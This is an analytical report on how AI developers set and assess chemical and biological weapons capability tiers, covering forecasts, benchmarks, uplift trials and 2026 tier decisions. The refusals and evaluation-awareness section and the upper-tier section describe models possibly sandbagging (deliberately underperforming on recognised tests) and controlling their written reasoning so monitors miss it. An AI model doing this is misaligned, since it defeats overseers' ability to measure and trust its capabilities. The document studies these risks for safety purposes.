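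Comparing the forecasts with a harm tier also requires a value for H. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, 0.3% would mean 300 expected deaths per year and 1.5% would mean 1,500. But 100,000 is only the minimum, and the 35 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list that killed at least that many people had an average toll of about 10 million. With that average, the same forecasts mean about 30,000 and 150,000 expected deaths per year, a hundred times as many. Natural epidemics since antiquity are a poor guide to a future human-caused one, but no better record exists.

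### Checking forecasters against a trial

The institute later compared forecasts with the result of a trial run by the non-profit Active Site, in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the three main tasks and 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

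Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test of laboratory knowledge and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Adjusting all their forecasts in the same direction, for example on the grounds that "experts are too cautious about AI", would fix one mistake and worsen the other.

Specialist knowledge didn't improve the forecasts much. The median virologist predicted 40% for the group with AI, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences noisy, but the result suggests that a panel estimating the stages of an attack should include both skilled forecasters and subject experts.

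After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked for their estimate if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The median rose to 0.7%, a little more than double the original 0.3%.

If all the risk came from beginners and nothing else changed, a fivefold rise in P should have raised the risk fivefold. The smaller increase would make sense if beginners with this kind of problem accounted for about a third of the original risk, since two-thirds of 0.3% plus five times the remaining third comes to 0.7%. The rest could come from states and trained scientists, who need less help, and from accidental releases, which the survey counted along with deliberate ones. Including accidents makes the forecasts harder to use for a tier about attacks, and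 it makes them depend partly on the disputed origin of COVID-19. A forecaster who believes the pandemic began with a laboratory accident could start from one such event in about 80 years, or 1.25% per year, which is about four times the median.

### Objections to experts' numbers

Critics doubt that estimates like these deserve any weight. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and found that studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods. Researchers have since run more surveys and trials, but the estimates still rest largely on judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, notes that experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data to calibrate on.

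Forecasts vary widely, which supports the critics. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Multiplying the stages' probabilities can make errors worse. If every probability in the invented attack is off by a factor of two in the same direction, P is off by a factor of 32, so the estimates with every probability too high and every probability too low differ by a factor of 1,024. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but experts who share a mistaken belief about AI are likely to err in the same direction at every stage.

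Murray and colleagues reply that a numerical estimate can at least be proven wrong. A prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold fails if damage stays flat, whereas almost any outcome is compatible with a "significant" increase. Such predictions are easier to test for cyberattacks, which happen every day, than for large human-caused epidemics, which are so rare that five years without one would be likely even after a tenfold rise in their probability. Testing biological estimates therefore requires predictions about smaller, more frequent events, such as how beginners will do in a trial. Active Site's trial tested such predictions and showed that forecasters can be badly wrong about one step between capability and harm. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions in advance for similar studies of cyberattacks.

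Another objection is that the parts of a model can influence each other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. One AI system may help with several stages of an attack, and better chances of success may tempt more people to try. If the system that doubled the chance of success at the first stage of the invented attack also doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would quadruple. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link.

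One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. An analyst can add a factor such as the attacker's skill and let it affect every stage. The drawback is that experts have to estimate many probabilities, 8 for a stage influenced by three yes-or-no factors and 1,024 for a stage influenced by ten. Standard networks also can't represent loops, so they don't easily model an attacker who changes plans when the defender does, which was Brown and Cox's main concern about terrorism.

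Waiting for better data won't fully solve the problem, because some of the data is becoming harder to collect. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will find it difficult to observe what attackers can do without it. That baseline would then have to come from experiments with volunteers.

The critics are right that nobody should read 0.0018 or 0.3% as a measurement. But a company that says a model is below its threshold has also made a judgement about attackers, stages and harm, and if it gives no numbers, outsiders can't tell which part they disagree with. Some conclusions also hold even when the estimates are far off. If the fourth stage has a probability of around 0.001 and the others are above 0.1, doubling every estimate wouldn't change which stage is the bottleneck, or where a developer should look first for dangerous improvements.

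### Leaving a margin for error

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from this uncertainty. It acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes may suggest a very broad range instead of a clear line, and argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. It recommends that developers and governments set these thresholds before harm occurs.

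The Berkeley paper defines intolerable risk much more broadly than mass death. Its definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss, and unwelcome changes to a society's values, whether they result from misuse, malfunction or a chain of other events. Expected deaths capture only part of this, so the paper recommends adding qualitative assessments of impact to the numbers and involving a range of groups in setting the thresholds.

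Two of its recommendations apply directly to the stage model: developers should test how capabilities interact, since several modest improvements can multiply into a large one, and they should build in a margin of safety. Suppose a tier-setter decides that an AI system may not add more than 0.0018 to the chance of success in the invented attack, which would double it. If tests might understate the system's help by a factor of three, the tier should start at a measured increase of 0.0006, which makes the capability threshold an improvement of one-third.

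It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Factors of three and 200 both err on the side of safety, and a factor of 200 would match the range of the middle half of the outbreak forecasts. But with a factor of 200, the tier would start at an improvement of 0.5%, which a slightly better search engine might reach. A margin wide enough to cover all the disagreement would put nearly every useful tool in the tier, so whoever sets the tier has to choose a smaller margin and accept some chance that it won't be enough.

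## What capability evaluations can say about a tier

Developers test for capability thresholds with harmless substitutes for an attack, from multiple-choice questions to weeks of laboratory work. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those furthest from real harm.

| Evaluation | What evaluators measure | Who does the task | Usual baseline | Part of a tier's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
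| Knowledge test | Correct answers about biology | The model alone | Scientists' scores | Whether the model has the information to help |
| Troubleshooting test | Correct diagnoses of failed experiments | The model alone | Specialists' scores | What the help is for |
| Design task | Quality of a design or laboratory plan | The model with software tools | Skilled people or existing software | Whether the model can replace an expert |
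| Expert red-teaming | Experts' ratings of the model's help | Experts with the model | The experts' own knowledge | How much the help adds for skilled people |
| Uplift trial on paper | Quality of answers or written plans | People with and without AI | The internet | How much the help adds for a given person |
| Laboratory trial | Completed laboratory work | Beginners with and without AI | The internet | The same, including physical work |

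Evaluations near the bottom of the table are closer to what the definitions describe, but they take longer and cost more. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company compares new models mainly with automated tests and saves uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it needs to know whether lighter safeguards are enough. The uplift figure it listed for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, therefore came from the older Claude Opus 4.

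### Questions about biology

Knowledge tests consist of questions with known answers. Anthropic uses four parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. They cover reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning how to assemble DNA. Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four, while Claude Sonnet 4 had beaten it on none. A low score is useful evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score shows only that its help isn't limited by missing information.

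The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is more practical. It asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories, and some questions include images. Anthropic notes that the human baseline comes from scientists answering questions in their own specialities. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

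The experts' score looks surprisingly low partly because of how the questions are marked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with 4 to 10 statements, where the person or model must identify all the correct ones. This turns a moderate advantage on each statement into a large one in the final score. For example, if a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of the questions right, while someone who judges 91% correctly will get about 57%.

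Scores from different companies may not be comparable either. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the questions without images, for which the expert baseline is 21.1%.

The VCT has the wrong baseline for a lower tier such as Anthropic's CB-1. The tier concerns how much the model helps a person with basic training, whereas the test compares the model alone with virologists. A model that outscores them can give expert advice when an expert writes the question, but a beginner may not know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to follow a correct one.

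### When a test is saturated

A test is saturated when its scores no longer help distinguish between the models that matter. This can happen because the models get almost everything right, or because they have all passed the score that was meant to cause concern. The VCT has saturated in the second way. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' 22.1% as notable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 39.7%, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. All three models beat the experts' score, though the test can still measure improvement.

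Even the improvement is becoming hard to interpret. When Anthropic recently updated how it runs the test, the order of two models reversed, though neither model had changed. Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55%, and Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for CB-1.

A saturated test rules out the reassuring argument that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous. To learn more, evaluators need a harder task or one that involves people.

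### Design tasks

In a design task, the model must produce something instead of choosing an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, includes several design tasks. On two that involve planning a complex laboratory process from start to finish, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

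The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89 on the first of these tasks, but that was the best of five attempts. Counting this way can raise a score a lot, since a model that passes a test 40% of the time will pass at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. Taking the best attempt makes sense if the user could recognise it, which an expert might do more easily than a beginner.

Another task tests whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening used by synthesis companies and would still work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether a design would work biologically. The automatic grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

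For the upper tier, CB-2, Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics test whether models can analyse unfamiliar RNA sequences and design better ones. They compare the models with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology, an unusually strong baseline. Mythos 5.1 scored above the group's 75th percentile at design and its 90th percentile at prediction, where one of the model's eight attempts beat the best human.

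This is relevant to a tier about replacing scarce specialists, but the people spent at most three hours on the task, and Dyno had already chosen the goal. The leader of a weapons project would have to decide what to pursue and keep making decisions for months. Anthropic calls success on the task "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to design new biological sequences. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it more time, more computing power and eight earlier attempts to learn from.

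In a second test with Dyno, models predict which altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 did better than a public protein model, but the test has no human baseline, so it can't show whether Mythos 5.1 matches a specialist.

### Asking experts to rate the help

Expert red-teaming covers more of the process. Specialists work with a model to develop a harmful scenario, then rate how much the model helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

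Two of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, meaning it is comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Neither the average of 2 nor the median of 3 describes the three experts' views well. The median among the biologists was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in related fields. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

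The rating needed to reach the upper tier depends heavily on the tier's wording. A rating of 2 could meet the old wording, "significantly help", but replacing a world-leading specialist seems to require a rating close to 4.

The experts' comments explain some of the gap. Mythos 5.1 was good at reviewing research and at logistics. However, it kept returning to the same design, gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes got the scale wrong by a factor of ten or more. Experienced users caught more of these mistakes. Anthropic had its own science fellows try to design an agent capable of mass harm, and reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible.

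One exercise came closer to testing whether a model can replace a specialist. Five biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

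That is more worrying than the red-team ratings, because generalists with AI nearly matched people with the relevant expertise. But there were only five teams, all had access to the model, and nobody tested the plans on real crops. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed, and a flaw like that may lower a plan's score by only a few marks but still ruin the project.

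### Uplift trials on paper

An uplift trial has a control group, so it tests more directly whether a model meets a tier's definition. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial with 8 to 10 people in each group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed no human uplift trials at the six other developers it checked, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

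The control group scored 25%. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times the control score, or 70%.

Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the trial was too small for that to be reassuring. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 group's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. If that is the uncertainty in the group's average, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%, so it could be above or below 70%. The control group's score is uncertain too.

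A threshold expressed as a multiple also depends heavily on the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, a perfect score would be only 4 times the baseline. If the control group had scored 40%, no model could have reached 2.8 times, because that would require a score of 112%. Better search engines could therefore raise the control score enough to make the threshold unreachable, without making AI any less helpful.

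A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant's plan had critical failures, and a plan can score well on nine steps but be useless because of the tenth. Counting these failures may be more informative. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5.

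If critical failures occurred independently and at random, a protocol would have about a 0.14% chance of containing none when the average is 6.6, and a 1.4% chance when the average is 4.3. Reducing the average by about a third would therefore make a protocol with no critical failures ten times as likely. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real failures probably cluster in the hardest steps. Opus 4.6 also did worse than its predecessor, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

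Zhang and colleagues tested people with little biology experience on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions both with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each, either with AI or without it. Access to AI made participants 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI outscored experts who used only the internet.

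The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. The comparison between beginners is more convincing. Models working alone often did better than people using them, so some participants must have ignored or spoiled good answers. As people learn to use AI, uplift could rise even if the models stay the same.

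### What happened in the laboratory

The Active Site trial, whose results forecasters failed to predict, is the closest published research has come to testing beginners' practical abilities. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI and the internet or only the internet. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

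Participants received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks involving growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded.

The trial had so few successes that its result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people per group for a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

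Other results were more favourable to AI. People who had it did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly all the sessions. In a statistical model that combined the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

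The trial's best estimate is below the threshold for a tier that starts at a doubling, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. It also covers only part of the definition. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only 156 hours in total. Anthropic's 2025 definition allowed a year, which is about 2,000 hours of full-time work.

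### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as telling by sight whether cells are healthy. If lacking it is a major barrier, a model that gives excellent written advice may still not help a beginner much.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. They think language models can describe in words what makes such projects succeed. After conversations with three models from 2024, they judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus, and concluded that AI could already guide motivated people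 to develop biological weapons.

Their evidence shows that the models could give good instructions, but nobody followed them in a laboratory. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could do difficult technical work, but not how many others tried and failed. Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money but failed repeatedly with biological agents.

The laboratory trial, published about two months later, is a serious problem for their conclusion. Participants had newer models with the safety filters turned off, but about 95% still didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught them things that text didn't. Using AI more didn't predict greater success at growing cells.

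But the trial also supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists usually teach it in person, but over half of the control group learned it from the internet in a few weeks. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Those are mistakes in explicit information, which a better model could correct.

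Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a real barrier, but it varies more than the simplest arguments on either side imply. Evaluators should find out why people failed at each stage before treating a low success rate as evidence that they lacked hands-on skill. If they failed because the advice was wrong, the barrier may disappear with the next model.

### Why results from 2025 don't settle the question

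The laboratory trial used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available near the end. Newer models are better at some of the tasks that held participants back. Sonnet 4, from one of the model families available in the trial, scored below the human baseline on LAB-Bench's questions about DNA sequences and assembly, but Opus 4.6 scored above that baseline on both topics. A repeat of the trial might find more uplift at the stage where participants got a lot of bad advice.

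A future trial might also find little change. Benchmark scores were already high in 2025, and participants still struggled to turn good advice into finished work. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Better models won't help people who don't show them the problem, although better interfaces might. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to start using specialised biological tools on people's behalf, so a future trial may need to test a set of connected tools.

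Frequent model releases make this hard to resolve. Planning, running and analysing a laboratory trial takes many months, and Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session. Anthropic has already followed Mythos 5.1 with a newer version, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Evaluators can't run an eight-week trial for every release, but they could repeat one at regular intervals and use quick tests in between to judge how much has changed.

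### Refusals and evaluation awareness

A capability test should measure what a model can do, but a model may score badly because it refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one set of tasks. This is a reasonable way to measure what an ordinary user gets, but it understates what someone could get after removing the safeguards. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Beam's weights are public, so someone could remove those safeguards, and the figure gives little evidence about Beam's capability tier.

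Anthropic deals with refusals by running many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual safeguards. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also suspects that some of the weaknesses experts found were worse in this version than in the released model, which modestly reduces its confidence in the results.

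Evaluation awareness is harder to handle. A model may behave differently than in ordinary use when it responds to signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an obvious scoring system. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately scores below its real ability. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, but it also found that the model was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so evaluators who rely on that reasoning to detect sandbagging may miss it.

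Most of these problems push scores down, so a high score is usually better evidence than a low one. Some push scores up instead. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found the questions from two public tests online, and a model may have seen such questions during training. Dyno's unpublished sequences avoid this problem. Evaluators can also compare several versions of a model and investigate any test on which a generally stronger version does unexpectedly badly.

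### How little evidence there is on chemical weapons

Almost all of this evidence is about biology. Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos 5.1 for CB-1 and CB-2 are all biological, and its main published evidence on chemical weapons is a set of ratings from three experts who disagreed sharply. The same system card includes an organic chemistry benchmark, but Anthropic presents it as a measure of usefulness to scientists.

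Earlier documents have a similar imbalance. The Mythos Preview system card has about one page on chemical risks and about nine on biological risks. The Opus 4.6 system card covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks on a single page, followed by several pages on biology. Reflection AI's report does have a separate section on chemical weapons.

Anthropic prioritizes biological tests because it considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. It expects that attackers would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause that much harm, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. This is a good reason to focus more on biological tests if the tier is about pandemics.

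It is a much weaker reason for a lower-severity tier. For example, a single chemical attack could exceed the 50-casualty figure in the American state laws, and a developer can't judge that risk from the VCT or a trial in which people grow cells. Researchers could run a chemical version of the laboratory trial with harmless substances, since the baseline and the comparison would work the same way.

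### Severity remains a judgement

None of these evaluations measures how many people an attack would kill. Even a perfect result in a laboratory trial would not test the severity part of CB-1, "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The participants produced a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and their results did not depend on how many people the dangerous one could kill.

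The design tasks don't fill this gap, because correctly predicting whether a virus shell will assemble doesn't show that a model could predict how a disease would spread through a population. Anthropic describes the assembly task as the simplest version of a much more complex prediction about whole viruses.

Red-teaming comes closest to assessing severity, because experts consider a complete scenario. But they start with scenarios that are supposed to be catastrophic, and on Anthropic's two scales they rate only how much the model helped and whether the plan was feasible. In its risk report, Anthropic supports its judgement about severity with past disasters and estimates of the economic cost of COVID-19.

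Developers could make this judgement easier to examine by asking the same experts to estimate a range of deaths for each scenario. The estimates would still be opinions, and the experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred, but readers could see whether a model fell below a tier because it gave too little help or because the experts expected too few deaths.

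## Deciding that a tier has been reached, and revising it

Evaluations are rarely conclusive, so a decision about a tier often depends on what the developer has to prove. When results are unclear, a developer that strengthens its safeguards only after showing that a model has reached the tier will keep the lighter ones, while a developer that has to rule the tier out will adopt the stronger ones.

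The costs of the two possible mistakes indicate how much evidence to ask for. A developer should apply the safeguards when

q > F / (F + M)

where q is the probability that the model has reached the tier, F is the cost of restricting a model that hasn't, and M is the expected harm from failing to restrict one that has. If M is nine times F, the safeguards are worth applying once q exceeds 10%. Waiting for 95% certainty would make sense only if an unnecessary safeguard were 19 times as bad as a missing one.

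### Precaution at the lower tier

Companies have mostly accepted this reasoning for their lower tiers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), although it wasn't sure the model had reached the capability threshold. The uplift trial was inconclusive because Opus 4 scored below the trigger by less than the margin of error. Anthropic later said the protections included classifiers (automated filters that check conversations in real time), rewards for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

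OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use websites and software on a user's behalf. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the launch as High. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 and later treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

Precaution lets a company act before the evidence is conclusive. But when a company says "we are treating this model as High", outsiders don't learn how likely it thinks it is that the model is dangerous, or what would change its mind. OpenAI handled this better in cybersecurity. It first said that its Astra model might reach the Critical level, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did, as it explained in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. When a company makes a precautionary decision, it should also say when it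 will make a firmer one.

The burden of proof can also affect how evaluators mark a test. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a biology model for approved organisations. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the results of a test of dangerous biological knowledge:

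| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score without credit for refusals | 63.3% | 78.3% |

OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign of High capability, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored just below that. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which raised the result to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the mark for High capability on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High.

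Counting every refusal as correct is the better default for a capability tier, even though it probably overstates what a model knows. Without this rule, Astra would score 15 points lower than a model with identical weights.

### Decisions about the upper tier

Developers have been more reluctant to declare that a model has reached an upper tier. The main decisions in 2026 were:

| Model | Date | Decision | What the developer or evaluators reported |
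| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Below the upper tier | No uplift yet for well-resourced actors developing novel weapons |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Below CB-2 | Significant uplift for such actors |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1, but below CB-2 | "Some uncertainty" about the judgement |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October | High, not Critical | High marks passed on three of four tests after adjustment |
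| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Below CB-2 | Large time savings, but plans with low feasibility |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High, not Critical | Mixed results from outside evaluators |

Anthropic kept the same tier decision between the first two rows, although its assessment changed a great deal. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The model could still fall below CB-2 because the tier, as reworded in May, requires a model to replace scarce specialists.

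Anthropic nevertheless launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August it narrowed the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but kept it in place for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says that perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

This was much safer than waiting for CB-2. But Anthropic added these restrictions at its own discretion, so it could also relax them without having to show that the danger had passed, whereas a tier is supposed to reduce that discretion.

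Because Anthropic was uncertain about Mythos 5.1, it gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the next release, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. Both claims could be true if Fable 5.1's filter mostly blocked harmless questions, but outsiders can't check this from the number of blocks alone.

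Mythos 5.2 also shows that a model can improve greatly and still fall below the tier. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to work on scientific scenarios for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 may have made the work about seven times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

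Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it above. The question is fair, because a reader can see that 3 out of 10 wasn't enough but can't tell whether 5 would have been.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) evaluates High and Critical biological capabilities separately. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability.

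Mowshowitz's best explanation for why some scores fell is that Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The model did show more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, but ordinary differences between tests could produce the same pattern. A developer must explain the lower scores if it has the burden of ruling out Critical, but can treat them as reassuring if it only has to act once Critical is proven. OpenAI kept the model at High, but it has started preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold, by developing four scenarios for closer analysis.

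### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

External reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Their main criticism is that the decision depends too much on the opinions of a few experts. There were only three for chemical weapons. If 20% of all qualified experts would have given the model the top rating, a panel of three would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of including none of them, compared with 11% for a panel of ten. More experts would help, but they are hard to recruit, and a larger panel could still share the same blind spots.

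The reviewers also suspect that one automated test didn't measure the model's full ability. In the RNA design task, people had up to three hours, while the model could use tools for up to two hours and was limited to one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Those tokens cost about $50 at the public price, while Anthropic pays specialists an estimated $150 to $250 per hour. The reviewers think the people had between 2 and 10 times the model's resources.

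Cost is a crude way to decide whether a comparison between a person and a model is fair. But CB-2 concerns teams with millions of dollars, which could easily spend more than $50. The model did better when Anthropic gave it a larger budget and earlier attempts to learn from, which supports the reviewers' suspicion that the standard score was too low.

They also criticise Anthropic for introducing no new automated tests for CB-2 since 28 May. A new test might not have been better, because months of scientific judgement are hard to capture in a test that a computer can mark. The complaint will become more serious if models improve faster than experts can evaluate them.

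The reviewers' main objection is that Anthropic published no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it let outsiders examine other dangers. They suggest giving an assessor the confidential evidence and publishing only the conclusions. This would expose sensitive details to a few more people and could delay a release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access and four days before the model's release, which suggests that the delay need not be long.

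The reviewers saw only what Anthropic had chosen to publish, so their agreement with Anthropic is not the independent check they are asking for.

### Warning levels between the tiers

One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 but add intermediate warning levels between them, on the grounds that honest evaluators will lean towards finding that a model has not reached CB-2. Showing that it has requires evidence about nearly the whole process, which no one can ethically test, whereas a developer can show that it hasn't by pointing to a missing step.

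A warning level would instead depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves or how often people have to correct it. The developer would decide beforehand which result calls for which action. The proposal doesn't specify the levels, but the published results make it possible to invent some:

| Invented warning level | Action agreed beforehand | Would any recent model have reached it? |
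| --- | --- | --- |
| The model saves a team more than ten working days | An outside assessment before release | Mythos 5.2, but not Opus 5.5 |
| Graders can't distinguish generalists using the model from specialists using it | Access to advanced biology only for verified users | Probably Mythos 5.1, though only five teams took part |
| Graders rate any plan at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility | CB-2 safeguards until an outside panel finds them unnecessary | Not Mythos 5.2 |

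These levels would answer Mowshowitz's question about which number matters. But a developer would have to choose them before testing the model, which is harder than choosing sensible-looking numbers after seeing the results. That difficulty is partly why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance.

Publishing the levels could also show attackers which steps developers consider most important. If every new model sets off a warning, people may treat the warnings as routine.

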